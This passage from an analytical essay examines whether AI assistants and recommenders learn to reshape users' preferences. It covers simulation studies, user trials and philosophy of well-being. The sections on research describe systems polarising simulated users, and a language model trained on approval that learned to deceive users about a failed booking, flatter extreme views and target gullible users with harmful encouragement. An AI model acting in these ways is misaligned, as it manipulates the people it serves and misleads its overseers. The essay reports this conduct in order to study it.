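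A myopic AI can also change people for the worse without any help. In Carroll and colleagues' clickbait example, a news feed can show a user ordinary news or misleading headlines. She is more likely to click on the misleading headlines, but they make her lose trust in the feed, and she then gives lower scores to what it shows her. To put illustrative numbers on this, suppose that she gives ordinary news 5 and clickbait 8, and that after one piece of clickbait she gives everything 1. Looking one step ahead, the system compares 8 with 5 and chooses clickbait. Looking three steps ahead, it compares 8 + 1 + 1 = 10 with at least 15, so it starts with ordinary news. (If the system knows which step is the last, clickbait still pays there.)

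A short horizon therefore removes the incentive to convert Bob but creates one to disillusion the news reader. The disillusioned reader doesn't agree with the system. The system changes her only because the act that changes her brings an immediate reward, and the system's horizon is too short to include the later loss.

Carroll and colleagues report that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. But a longer horizon gives a system time to discover other strategies, such as encouraging addictive viewing. They also construct a case in which influencing a person scores higher only at intermediate horizons. Leaving her alone scores 1 per step. Influencing her scores −10 on each of the first two steps and 9 on the third, and the score then falls by one each step. Influence gives the higher total at horizons of 6 to 15 steps and the lower total at every other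 length. Shortening the horizon from 20 steps to 10 would therefore create an incentive to influence her, and shortening it further to 5 would remove that incentive.

### Giving the present self more weight

Another remedy is to keep the long horizon and give Marta's present self more say. Her present self rates Cultivate 4 points below Leave, at 2 against 6. Each later self adds 3 points to Cultivate's lead, because a cultivated self rates her life 9 and a natural self would have rated hers 6. With *n* later selves, Cultivate leads on the total by 3n − 4, so it loses 12 to 11 with one later self and wins 20 to 18 with two.

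An assistant that uses the total also does better by changing Marta quickly. If her tastes took three of the six years to change, three selves would lose 4 points each and three would gain 3 each, and Leave would then win by 36 to 33.

Suppose each of *n* later selves has a weight of 1 and the present self has a weight of *w*. Leave scores 6w + 6n, and Cultivate scores 2w + 9n. To prevent cultivation, the present self needs a weight of 3n/4 to tie and more than that to win. The threshold is 3.75 with five later selves and 30 with forty. Any fixed weight is too small if the life is long enough. A weight of 10, for example, loses once there are fourteen later selves.

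We could instead give the present self a fixed share of the total weight, as Pettigrew's formula allows. The threshold of 3/7 that applied to Marta's six years would then hold however long she lives, because the present self's weight, 3n/4, is always 3/7 of the total. But with forty later selves, each would have only 1/70 of the weight, and a present self who disliked exercise might overrule all forty who were glad of it.

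Later selves who score their lives highly enough can still outvote the present self, even if she has a fixed three-quarters share of the vote. If each cultivated self gives her life a score of *c*, the present self needs a share of at least (c − 6)/(c − 2) to prevent this, which reaches nine tenths when *c* is 42. Unless scores are capped, only a share of 1 is certain to be enough, and then the later selves have no vote.

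The extra weight also goes to whoever is the present self when the assistant does the calculation. If the assistant recalculates every January, it could propose a change so small that this year's Marta hardly minds. Next January, the slightly altered Marta would have the extra weight and could approve another small change.

### Limiting how strongly a self can vote

Since enthusiasm can outweigh any fixed share, we might limit how much a single self's enthusiasm counts, for example by rescaling each self's scores so that her worse option gets 0 and her better one gets 1. This at least stops influence from winning when every self opposes it, because a self who prefers inaction gives influence 0, however high she originally scored it.

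It also protects Marta at first. Under Leave, all six selves prefer the life they have, so Leave scores 6. Under Cultivate, the present self gives 0 and the five cultivated selves give 1 each, so Cultivate scores 5.

But this assumes that Marta's natural selves would all have preferred the choir. Over six years, she might well have had a year or two when she would rather have stayed at home with a film, perhaps after an illness or a quarrel. Her selves from those years would exist under Leave and give it 0.

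| Natural selves who would prefer Cultivate | Score for Leave | Score for Cultivate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 5 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 |

With two such years, Cultivate wins by 5 to 4. The cultivated selves can win by being uniform, even though they can no longer win by being enthusiastic. People left to themselves have doubts and changes of mood, and an assistant that removes these gains a point for every dissenting year it prevents.

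A longer life doesn't help Marta. With *n* later selves, Cultivate scores *n*, and Leave scores *n* + 1 minus the number of natural dissenters. Leave therefore loses with only two dissenting years, whether she has five years ahead of her or fifty, and a longer life will usually contain more of them. If we combine the limit with extra weight for the present self, her weight must exceed the number of dissenting years. That is much less demanding than 3*n*/4 if she seldom changes her mind, but the assistant would have to know how often she would dissent under Leave, which it may never choose.

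### Politicians who reshape their electorate

Elected politicians also face the temptation to win by changing who votes. James Michael Curley, mayor of Boston four times in the first half of the twentieth century, was supported by the city's poor Irish residents and opposed by its richer Protestants of English descent. *The Curley Effect* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2005) argues that he used public jobs, spending on Irish neighbourhoods and insulting speeches to encourage his opponents to leave. Boston's population grew by 19.5 per cent between 1910 and 1950, compared with 63.9 per cent for the whole country. The paper describes Curley as someone who kept winning, but he also lost at least five mayoral elections, most of them after 1930, when many of his opponents had already left.

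In their model, a mayor taxes the rival group and gives the money to his own supporters, wasting some of it along the way. The tax makes rivals move out. The mayor gains votes if enough of them leave, if people vote strongly along group lines, and if the waste isn't too great. Reshaping the electorate helps the mayor less when the challenger is likely to come from his own group.

As with influence in Theorem 1, the harm comes early and the votes come later, so a leader with a longer time horizon has more reason to adopt the policy. This contradicts the common view that far-sighted rulers take better care of their subjects. The leader also gains more when people move away more readily, just as an assistant has more to gain from a user whose tastes change easily. The mayor's own supporters can end up poorer, because the two groups' work is complementary and wages may fall when the rivals leave.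 Their continued votes are therefore weak evidence that he has helped them.

The comparison fails in an important respect. Curley's opponents kept their views when they moved to suburbs such as Brookline and Newton, and anyone could still have asked what they thought of him. If the assistant cultivated Marta, her natural selves would never exist, so nobody could ask them. Curley also relied on supporters who were already loyal to him, while the assistant creates the preferences that favour it. The mayor in the model wants to stay in office, but an assistant may get nothing from Marta's approval except a higher score in training.

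An earlier working paper, Glaeser and Shleifer's *The Curley Effect* (2002), includes a second model that is closer to Marta's case because the population is fixed and policy affects how people come to vote. Workers can become managers if they pay for an education. Since people vote partly by class, a party that depends on workers loses support when they become managers. It can prevent this by taxing managers more heavily, so that fewer workers find the education worthwhile. The party keeps the supporters it has and doesn't convert anyone, so the closest parallel is an assistant that stops a person's preferences from developing.

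Glaeser and Shleifer apply this model to the British Labour Party before Tony Blair, citing top tax rates of up to 83 per cent and the nationalisation of heavily unionised industries. These policies are weak evidence of a plan to keep people in the working class, because governments have other reasons for high taxes and public ownership, such as raising revenue and reducing inequality.

### Influence with and without a plan

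It can be hard to tell whether a politician has reshaped an electorate on purpose. Curley openly wanted his opponents gone, but Coleman Young, who was first elected mayor of Detroit in 1973, always claimed to support integration. Between 1970 and 1990, the black share of the city's population rose from 43.7 to 75.7 per cent, and Young won all his later elections by more than the four points of his first victory. Glaeser and Shleifer believe his policies drove white residents away, but say they cannot be sure he designed them to. They also mention suburbanisation, the decline of the car industry and racist hostility to Young.

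An assistant could likewise change Marta with or without a plan. A planning assistant would predict that she will come to prefer evenings at home and give them high scores, and it would steer her toward that preference for that reason. Another assistant might not predict her future preferences at all. Its training would have reinforced habits, such as suggesting one more film, that happened to make people easier to satisfy and so led to higher scores.

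Carroll and colleagues' definition of influence incentives covers both assistants, because it compares the best policies with the inaction baseline, regardless of what the AI intends. They give the example of an objective that rewards an AI only for acting at random, which creates an influence incentive if random actions happen to change people's preferences. Some other researchers use a narrower definition, which counts only cases where the AI could raise its score by controlling the person's preferences. That definition is based on the assumption that accidental changes are less dangerous, which Carroll and colleagues think is often wrong in practice.

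An influence incentive also doesn't guarantee either kind of influence, because training may never find the best policy. Only experiments can show how often it does. But the difference between the two assistants matters for prevention. If developers block one way of changing Marta, a planning assistant can look for another, including one that never came up in training. An assistant with a trained habit is more likely to repeat what worked before. The habit may be easier to correct once developers notice it, but they won't find it by looking for a hidden intention.

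Repeated training can also give a system the effects of planning even when each of its decisions looks short-sighted. Carroll and colleagues describe a video recommender, similar to one YouTube used in 2016, that chooses each video by predicting how long the user's whole session will last. It doesn't plan a sequence of videos. But its developers keep retraining it on recorded session lengths, so its predictions gradually take in the effects of its own later recommendations. Carroll and colleagues show that if the predictions become accurate enough, the recommender ends up with the same policy as a system that plans whole sessions. Real recommenders may fall well short of this because their predictions are imperfect, their users and videos keep changing, and platforms often rearrange the results to add variety.

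## Do AI systems change their users' preferences in practice?

People who worry about assistants like Marta's may be making any of three claims: that training can reward a system for influencing people, that a system has learned to influence them, or that people's preferences have lastingly changed as a result. There is good evidence that training can reward influence and that systems can learn it, but nearly all of it comes from simulations. The evidence about real people is thinner. In one large randomised trial, four weeks with a friendlier chatbot modestly changed what people wanted. But the researchers had built in the friendliness themselves, so the trial doesn't show that a system learned to influence people. They also took their last measurements as the four weeks ended, so it doesn't show whether the change lasted.

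### Recommender systems with simulated users

The early studies used simulated users because nobody can look up a real person's preferences to check whether an algorithm has changed them. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) began with a system that predicts what people will click on. It can improve its predictions by learning more about its users, making them more predictable, or driving away the less predictable ones. Developers might hope to prevent the last two by rewarding the system only for its immediate results.

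Krueger and colleagues tested this hope with a small game in which a learner's reward depends on its current move and its previous one:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gains half a point now and loses a full point in the next round. A learner that maximizes only its current-round score should therefore defect. A learner that cooperates is accepting a loss now for a later gain, much as Marta's assistant would if it put up with her early objections.

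With ordinary training, the learners almost always defected. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, the learners then often cooperated, although each still learned only from its current reward. This happened because the copying favoured learners that happened to give up some reward now for more later. Another common method, Q-learning, sometimes failed even without copying. In three of five runs, the learner kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. Because it usually repeated its last move, cooperation mostly earned it 0 and defection −0.5, so it wrongly estimated that cooperation was at least as rewarding.

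They also tried moving the learners between copies of the game, so that any later benefit went to a different learner. This mostly solved the problem in the game, but not in a toy news service where showing a topic always increased users' interest in it. There, population-based training made the recommender more accurate sooner and changed users' interests faster and further. The simulation's rules guaranteed that users would change, but the training method affected how much, even though the developers' measure of success stayed the same. So developers can't assume that a system given a short horizon will behave as if it had one.

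In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) looked at a system that is meant to plan ahead. They use "user tampering" to mean that such a system influences people's opinions to get more clicks from them later. They distinguish between tampering that a system could learn and tampering that it actually exploits. A system exploits tampering if its recommendations differ from those the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on what people like.

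Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that shows each user 30 political posts, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source for each one. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10 per cent chance of clicking on either of the other kinds. Each time she sees a right-wing post, her chance of clicking on left-wing posts rises, up to a limit of 75 per cent. They based this rule on research suggesting that exposure to opposing views on social media can polarise people.

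The trained system spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying which political side a user was on. In the second quarter it mainly showed left-wing users right-wing posts, which they seldom clicked on, and in the second half it showed them what they now preferred. It did the reverse with right-wing users and left centrists alone, since the simulation's rules prevented it from polarising them. A rough calculation shows why this strategy could increase total clicks. Showing a user seven opposing posts instead of seven from her own side loses about two clicks, but if those posts shift her preferences as far as possible, the last 15 posts would get about 11 clicks instead of 6. The system used the same strategy on users it hadn't encountered in training.

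In this simulation, training rewarded the system for influencing users, and it learned to do so. It kept arriving at the manipulative policy even though a cruder, mostly harmless one got about as many clicks by recommending at random for a third of the session and then sticking with whatever had worked best. The result doesn't show how often a real recommender would do the same, because Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the polarisation rule themselves and left out everything else that affects people's politics.

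### Putting a penalty on preference shifts

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, published two years before the paper that introduced the DR-MDP, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried to predict and discourage such changes. They trained a model to infer, from records of what users had seen and chosen, how each user's preferences were developing. Before releasing a new recommender, a developer could then simulate how the same users would change under it.

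They also proposed a penalty for moving people away from preferences that the developer has some reason to trust. One such set is the preferences a user started with. Another is the preferences of her natural self, which Carroll and colleagues estimated by simulating a recommender that picks items at random. If r(x; u) is how much a person with preferences *u* values item *x*, the system maximises the expected value of

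r(xₜ; uₜ) + ν₁ r(xₜ; u₀) + ν₂ r(xₜ; uₜⁿ)

where uₜ is what she wants now, u₀ is what she wanted at the start, uₜⁿ is what she would naturally have come to want by now, and ν₁ and ν₂ set the strength of the penalty. This amounts to an election with three voters. The user's current self votes, along with her original self and a natural self who may never exist.

The experiment gave the three sets of preferences equal weight. The simulated users began with similar tastes. Carroll and colleagues made users choose more predictably if their tastes fell in either of two regions, which made those users easier to serve. The table gives each recommender's total score by each set of preferences (the sums differ slightly because of rounding).

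| Recommender | Current self | Original self | Natural self | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Far-sighted, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Far-sighted, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the far-sighted system did in simulation what Marta's assistant does in the invented case. It steered users into one of the easy regions, where they were more satisfied than under any other recommender, but their original and natural selves would have scored the same recommendations below zero. The penalty reversed this, but it also cut the current self's score from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but it is about 30 per cent, and a company that earns its money from engagement might not consider that slight.

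The penalty still worked when the system trained only on predicted users, as it would have to in practice. Trained this way, the penalised version scored 15.52 in total on the simulated users' true preferences, and the unpenalised version scored 3.36. But the predictions could overrate a bad system. They gave the unpenalised far-sighted recommender 8.91 when its true total was 6.33, although they still ranked it below the penalised one.

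It is also unclear what the penalty protects, since a random feed may change people's tastes in its own way. The penalty also discourages changes that a person would welcome, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that it will sometimes count against harmless systems. They chose a simulation in which a far-sighted system would benefit from changing people, and they wrote that nobody had yet measured how much unwanted influence real recommenders have.

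### Language models trained on approval

A chatbot can influence people in more ways than a recommender, because it writes its own content and can adapt it to the person. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to earn its users' approval. Other language models simulated the users and rated the chatbot's replies. After each round, training made the chatbot more likely to write replies like the best-rated ones and less likely to write replies like the worst-rated ones.

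The model had already been through safety training and almost always behaved well at the start. Within a few rounds, it was encouraging users who were tempted by drugs or violence if they would rate encouragement more highly. When a ticket-booking tool failed, it learned to claim success or suggest that the trip might be a bad idea. It also learned to agree strongly with users' political opinions, however extreme.

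Williams and colleagues then had most of the simulated users in the therapy conversations reward good advice and only a few reward harmful encouragement. Even when these few were 2 per cent of users, the model learned to recognise them from hints in their background that they were gullible or overdependent, and it still behaved properly with everyone else. The trained models often did no worse than before on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Mixing safety examples into the training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the test scores. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

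These experiments are strong evidence that a language model can learn to influence people when training rewards it for doing so, but they are not evidence that anyone's preferences changed. The user who wants drugs already wanted them before the conversation, and the traveller with no ticket has acquired a false belief. The closest parallel to Marta is a set of conversations with users who are unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and more users went ahead. Williams and colleagues had set up the conversations so that users who went ahead enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly, which they themselves call unrealistic.

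### Four weeks with a friendlier chatbot

To find out whether people change, researchers need real participants and a comparison group. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, recruited 2,028 adults in the UK, 1,996 of whom had at least one conversation with a chatbot. Participants were meant to talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the chatbot's internal activity to create five levels of "relationship-seeking", from cold and formal to very warm and personal. They randomised the level, whether people discussed personal matters or UK policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

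After the first conversation, people rated the warmer chatbots 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a scale of 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. Their attachment didn't fade in the same way. Over the month, users of the warmer chatbots reported about 6 points more sadness at the end of each week's conversations. At the end of the trial, they also rated themselves about 6 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future, after Kirk and colleagues adjusted for each person's answer at the start. The two groups did not differ detectably in emotional or social health.

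The increased desire for AI companionship is the best experimental evidence here that a chatbot's behaviour can change what people want. It also makes it hard to count the votes of a user's later selves. If Marta's later selves vote by what they seek out, they favour the companion more than they would have without it, but if they vote by how much they enjoy it, their support is falling. About 23 per cent of participants grew more attached while enjoying the chatbot less, and 45 per cent grew more attached while enjoying it more. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who used a warmer chatbot instead of a colder one, one more person became more attached while enjoying it less.

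A separate group of 1,506 people had one session and answered questions roughly a month later. The chatbot's warmth made no detectable difference to their interest in AI companionship. The effect therefore seems to depend on repeated use, although Kirk and colleagues didn't randomly assign people to one session or four weeks. The trial also can't show whether the change lasts, because it measured people's intentions on the final day. Its main comparison is between warmer and colder chatbots, so it doesn't show how people would have changed without a chatbot.

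The researchers controlled the chatbot's warmth directly, so it hadn't learned to be warm by pursuing approval. They also examined 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour had risen by nearly one point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model was a little over halfway between the trial's neutral setting and the moderately warm setting that had the strongest effects on attachment. These findings make the trial relevant to products people use, but they don't establish why those products became warmer. Developers may have trained them on users' ratings, or may have decided that a warm assistant was better.

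In 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published another four-week trial, in which 981 people used ChatGPT. The researchers randomised whether participants typed or spoke and what they talked about. People who chose to use ChatGPT more tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. But the researchers didn't randomise how much people used it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use instead of the other way round.

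### What users say in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, whereas trials involve a few thousand people who know they are being studied. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. Another Claude model classified the conversations so that the researchers could study patterns without reading individual chats. In a check against human ratings, over 95 per cent of the model's judgements were within one level of severity.

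The researchers looked for conversations that could lead a user to believe something false, make value judgements that were not really her own, or act in ways that didn't fit her values. Severe cases of each type occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Milder cases were much more common in some areas, and about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of one of the three. In a typical case, a user would ask whether her partner was manipulative or whether she had behaved badly, and accept the assistant's answer.

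Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened, and found that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent. Some users had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, and soon regretted it because the words didn't feel like theirs. Most of those who had adopted false beliefs expressed no regret and kept believing them.

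The study detected no case in which a user's value judgements had actually become distorted, but its method could hardly have detected a case like Marta's. The method relied on users recognising the harm and saying so in the same conversation. If an assistant changed someone's values and she was happy with the result, she would have nothing to complain about, so the study would miss such changes however common they were.

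In a separate set of conversations that people had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three harms got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Real users therefore gave the kind of approval that Williams and colleagues had to simulate, and a developer who trained a model on such ratings could be rewarding it for taking over people's judgement. Sharma and colleagues add that the ratings may instead reflect a genuine wish to defer to someone else, which would make them less troubling. They also found that risky conversations became more common in the rated data between late 2024 and late 2025, but couldn't tell whether the models, the users or the sort of person who leaves ratings had changed.

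### The campaign to bring back GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from the ChatGPT menu. Many users protested. Some missed its way of writing or had built their work around it, while others said they had lost a friend or a partner. OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. When the company retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026, users campaigned again, though OpenAI said only 0.1 per cent of users were still choosing it each day.

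The campaign shows that some people had come to care about one particular system and didn't regard a more capable one as a substitute. They presumably didn't have this preference before they used GPT-4o. In that limited sense, GPT-4o helped create its own supporters, who influenced a product decision when OpenAI gave way in August.

Users' attachment doesn't show that anyone engineered it. The best evidence that someone did comes from April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered people too much. The company later said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have contributed. That is a real example of the kind of problem Williams and colleagues simulated. But the update can't explain the loyalty of people who liked the model before its release or long after its withdrawal. People also become attached to things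 nobody designed for the purpose. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, sadness at the end of each week's conversations grew over the month even among users of the cold, formal chatbots, though more slowly.

The campaign also doesn't show that the users were mistaken. Someone who finds a system comforting or useful may be right about that, and grief at losing it is no more a sign of error than grief at losing a favourite café. Her preference came from using the product, but that doesn't make it a mistake, since most people also come to love a friend or an instrument by spending time with it. The strength of the protest is still poor evidence that GPT-4o was good for people, because those who lost interest in it or came to regret the time they had spent on it had no reason to campaign. To decide how much weight to give the campaigners' preferences, we would want to know what they wanted before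 they used GPT-4o and what they would have wanted without it, and nobody recorded either.

### A study that could settle the question

A decisive study would need to begin by asking people who don't yet use an assistant how they want to spend their time, whom they want to see and what they want help with. Where possible, it would also give them real choices, such as between a concert ticket and a subscription, because people may not choose what they say they want. The researchers would then randomly assign them to one of three groups. One would get an assistant trained to earn users' approval over months, another would get the same assistant without that training, and the third would get no assistant. Comparing the first two groups would show whether the training changed users' preferences. The third group would show how preferences change without an assistant.

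The researchers would repeat the questions during the period of use, at the end, and again six months or a year after taking the assistants away. A preference that disappears within weeks of losing the assistant may have been little more than a habit. The researchers could also ask people to compare the size of changes in their own preferences, as in Pettigrew's method for matching scales. This would help show whether a higher score meant a stronger preference or just more generous scoring.

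At each point, researchers would also ask participants whether they endorse the change. Kirk and colleagues asked participants whether their interest in AI companionship had changed and whether they expected to miss the chatbot, but the measures they describe don't include whether participants were glad of the change. Asking only at the end wouldn't be enough, because the assistant may have influenced the answer. Before the study begins, participants should say how they would feel about coming to prefer, for example, quiet evenings with an assistant to evenings with friends. Afterwards, they should see their earlier answers and say whether they stand by them.

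Someone who would have welcomed the change beforehand and is glad of it afterwards is like Diana, the tired user who wants her AI trainer to get her moving. Someone who objected beforehand but is glad afterwards is like Marta. A third person might object both before and after and still want the new thing, like a smoker who wishes she didn't want to smoke. An assistant that looked only at her requests would count her as approving of the change.

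The study would need to be large, and researchers would have to look beyond averages. If an assistant learned to target 2 per cent of users and moved each of them by 50 points on a 100-point scale, the average would move by only 1 point. Researchers would therefore have to decide in advance which people might be most susceptible and examine them separately. They would also need participants to consent to the risk of being changed, and asking for this consent may put off the people they most need to study.

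Even a perfect trial would identify natural selves only for groups. Suppose 30 per cent of people with the approval-trained assistant came to prefer evenings at home, compared with 10 per cent of people without an assistant. If the assistant never prevented that change in anyone, it would have caused about two thirds of the new preferences in its group. But the researchers couldn't tell whose preferences it had changed. If Marta had taken part, neither she nor her assistant would know whether she would have left the choir anyway.

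## Is a person better off for being given preferences that are then satisfied?

Proof that the assistant gave Marta her taste for evenings at home wouldn't by itself show that it had harmed her. In year five she wants those evenings and gets them, and she rates her life 9, while her natural self would have rated hers 6. If gaining a desire and having it satisfied makes a person better off, the assistant has helped her, and concern for her well-being gives us no reason to stop it from winning the vote.

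The answer depends on what makes a life go well for the person living it. Hedonists think pleasure does, so they would ask only whether Marta gets more pleasure from the films than from the choir. On an objective list theory, things like friendship and knowledge are good for her whether or not she wants them, so losing her friends could be bad for her even if she stopped missing them. The problem is hardest for desire satisfactionism, the theory that a person's life goes better the more she gets what she wants, because the assistant can change the wants by which her life is judged. *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* points out that there seem at first to be two ways to satisfy a preference, by changing the world to fit the preference or by changing the preference to fit the world.

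### Rawls's objection and Barry's reply

In 1982, the philosopher John Rawls objected to utilitarian theories that measure well-being by desire. He argued that they reduce people to "bare persons", who would take up new aims and abandon old loyalties whenever this promised more satisfaction overall. If Marta were like this, she would give up her friends once someone offered her a taste that was easier to satisfy.

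Barry (1989), in *Utilitarianism and Preference Change*, accepted that a person would be better off for being given preferences that are then satisfied if the ideal were for each person to have as many satisfied desires as possible. But he thought it more plausible that what is good for a person is getting what she actually wants. He adapted a slogan from population ethics, where some philosophers favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. Barry's desire theorists favour satisfying the desires people have but are neutral about creating new desires that will be satisfied.

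Dietz (2023), in *Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires*, sets out two opposing views. On the proactive view, gaining a new satisfied desire directly benefits a person. On the reactive view, only satisfying desires she already has can do so. Both sides can agree that a new desire is sometimes useful, as when a taste for running helps someone who already wanted to get fit. They disagree about whether having a new satisfied desire is a benefit in itself.

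If Marta's scores measure how satisfied her desires are, the proactive view favours Cultivate, which has the higher total. On the reactive view, the extra satisfaction of her later selves is no benefit, because it comes from desires the assistant created.

### A drug, a tree, a pill and a machine

Parfit imagined injecting someone with a drug whose only effect is to make her wake every morning with a strong desire for more of it. She can always satisfy this desire immediately, but Parfit didn't think the drug would benefit her. In a similar example from the philosopher Christoph Fehige, we paint a tree in Sydney red and then give a woman called Kate a pill that makes her want that tree to be red. It is hard to see how this benefits Kate.

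A defender of the proactive view can explain at least the first of these cases with Bykvist's distinction between preferring something to its alternative and positively favouring it. He prefers not having a headache to having one, but he feels neutral about not having one. Otherwise, we could improve our lives by acquiring desires not to have headaches and then satisfying them. Parfit's drug may likewise relieve a craving each morning without giving the person anything she favours. If Marta only feels uneasy without her films, the assistant has given her something like the drug, but if she looks forward to them and enjoys them, it has given her something she positively favours.

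Richard Arneson's example is closer to her case. He imagines that he is married to Sam, committed to his family and friends, and devoted to philosophy and mountain biking. Someone offers him a pill that would replace all these desires with a taste for casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television, and increase his lifetime satisfaction. Unlike the drug, the pill removes attachments he already has. In *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, St. Jules changes the new desire to one for learning about the world, so the man would leave Sam and spend his days happily reading science. This version is harder to dismiss because the new life isn't degraded, yet many people would still refuse the pill.

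*The Desire Machine* considers an extreme case. It starts from Robert Nozick's experience machine, which gives its users any experiences they like, though nothing in their simulated lives is real. Most people think entering it would be bad for them, which is a well-known objection to hedonism. The desire machine leaves the world alone and alters the user's brain so that she wants everything that actually happens. All her desires are then really satisfied, so a desire satisfactionist can't object that her life is an illusion. But she has no reason to change anything, and she sinks into lethargy.

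The same paper explains why it is hard to avoid recommending the machine. If we judge a change of desires by the desires a person had beforehand, almost every change looks like a mistake, since someone who loses a desire will usually stop working to fulfil it. By that standard, we should never have given up what we wanted at five. If we judge by the desires the person has afterwards, a new desire is better the easier it is to satisfy. It would be better to want to take up woodworking than to want to go to Mars, and best of all to want whatever is going to happen anyway. Training an assistant to satisfy Marta favors easy desires for the same reason.

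### What the reactive view leaves out

Ordinary experience supports the proactive view. Dietz borrows an example from the philosopher Chris Heathwood, in which someone introduces a friend to a hobby or a dish that the friend will come to love. This seems good for the friend, although she didn't want it before. The life of a person who cares about almost nothing also seems to lack something, even if she has no frustrated desires.

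A defender of the reactive view might reply that the friend already wanted to enjoy herself, and the hobby is just a way to do that. This reply works for many hobbies, but it makes the view less useful to Marta, who presumably also wants pleasant evenings. The reply also doesn't help a person who has lost interest in everything, including enjoying herself.

Another argument is that it seems bad for someone to be given a desire she can never satisfy. If so, we have some reason to say that being given one she will satisfy is good for her. Dietz notes a similar puzzle in population ethics. Many people think we have a duty not to create miserable people but no duty to create happy ones, and a good explanation of that difference might also help defend the reactive view.

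The badness of death is harder for the reactive view to explain. Death is usually bad because it deprives a person of the good things her life would have contained. If satisfying future desires is no benefit, death deprives her only of what she already wants. But a newborn has no plans, a carefree teenager may not think beyond the summer, and someone with a broken heart may want nothing from the years ahead. All three would lose a great deal by dying, and much of it would have come from satisfying desires they hadn't yet formed.

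The people in these examples gain new desires without giving up old ones that matter to them, whereas Marta would lose her loyalty to her friends. On the proactive view, new satisfied desires can still benefit a person when they displace ones she already has, because a displaced desire is one more loss to weigh against the gains. In Marta's case, her present self loses 4 points, while her later selves' satisfaction is 15 points higher in total.

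The reactive view better explains why displacement is troubling. Desires are supposed to guide how we change the world, so changing a desire to match the world can look like cheating, much as it would be cheating to make our beliefs true by changing the world to match them. The philosopher Connie Rosati argues that what is good for a person must suit her. If hypnosis or indoctrination makes someone care about new things, she has been changed to fit them, which doesn't make them suit her. Dietz also thinks the reactive view fits better with the idea that well-being is subjective. The proactive view treats satisfied desires the way hedonists treat pleasure, as an objective good that benefits a person even if she doesn't care about having more of it.

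### Why the reactive view is hard to state

Dietz finds these attractions real but doubts that anyone can turn them into an acceptable theory. In his example, someone hypnotises a woman into wanting a copy of *The Song of Roland*. Even if the hypnosis didn't benefit her, now that she wants the book, getting it would be good for her. Dietz calls this principle Post-Acquisition Benefit. Now suppose that the hypnosis hasn't happened yet and a bystander can't prevent it. If the bystander orders the book today so that it arrives when she wants it, he benefits her too, a principle Dietz calls Bystander Benefit.

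Both principles seem right for Marta. Once she prefers films, a good film is better for her than a dull one, whatever the assistant did to her. A friend who knows that the assistant will change her, and can't stop it, helps her by saving up for a projector. But if satisfying these desires benefits her, it is hard to see how creating and then satisfying them could fail to benefit her.

Fehige's antifrustrationism removes the conflict by holding that a frustrated desire is bad for a person but a satisfied one has no positive value. Peter Singer compares this to a ledger in which each new desire is a debt and satisfying it only cancels the debt. The hypnotised woman who gets her book is then as well off as she was before the hypnosis, but once she has the desire, she is better off with the book than without it.

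Whether this protects Marta depends on how we measure her frustration. We could treat a score of 10 as complete satisfaction and add up how far each self falls short. Or we could count a self as frustrated only if she would have preferred the other life, and measure how much she would have preferred it.

| Measure of frustration | Leave | Cultivate |
|---|---|---|
| Shortfall from 10 | 6 × 4 = 24 | 8 + (5 × 1) = 13 |
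| Shortfall from the life she prefers | 0 | 4 |

By the first measure, the assistant should cultivate Marta, because cultivated selves have smaller debts. By the second, it should leave her alone, but only because all her natural selves prefer the choir. If one of them had come to prefer films without help, and scored the two lives as a cultivated self does, Leave would have a frustration of 8 and would lose. Antifrustrationism is neutral about adding satisfied desires but favours removing unsatisfied ones. By its standard, an assistant could do well by talking Marta out of anything difficult, and the desire machine would be a complete success.

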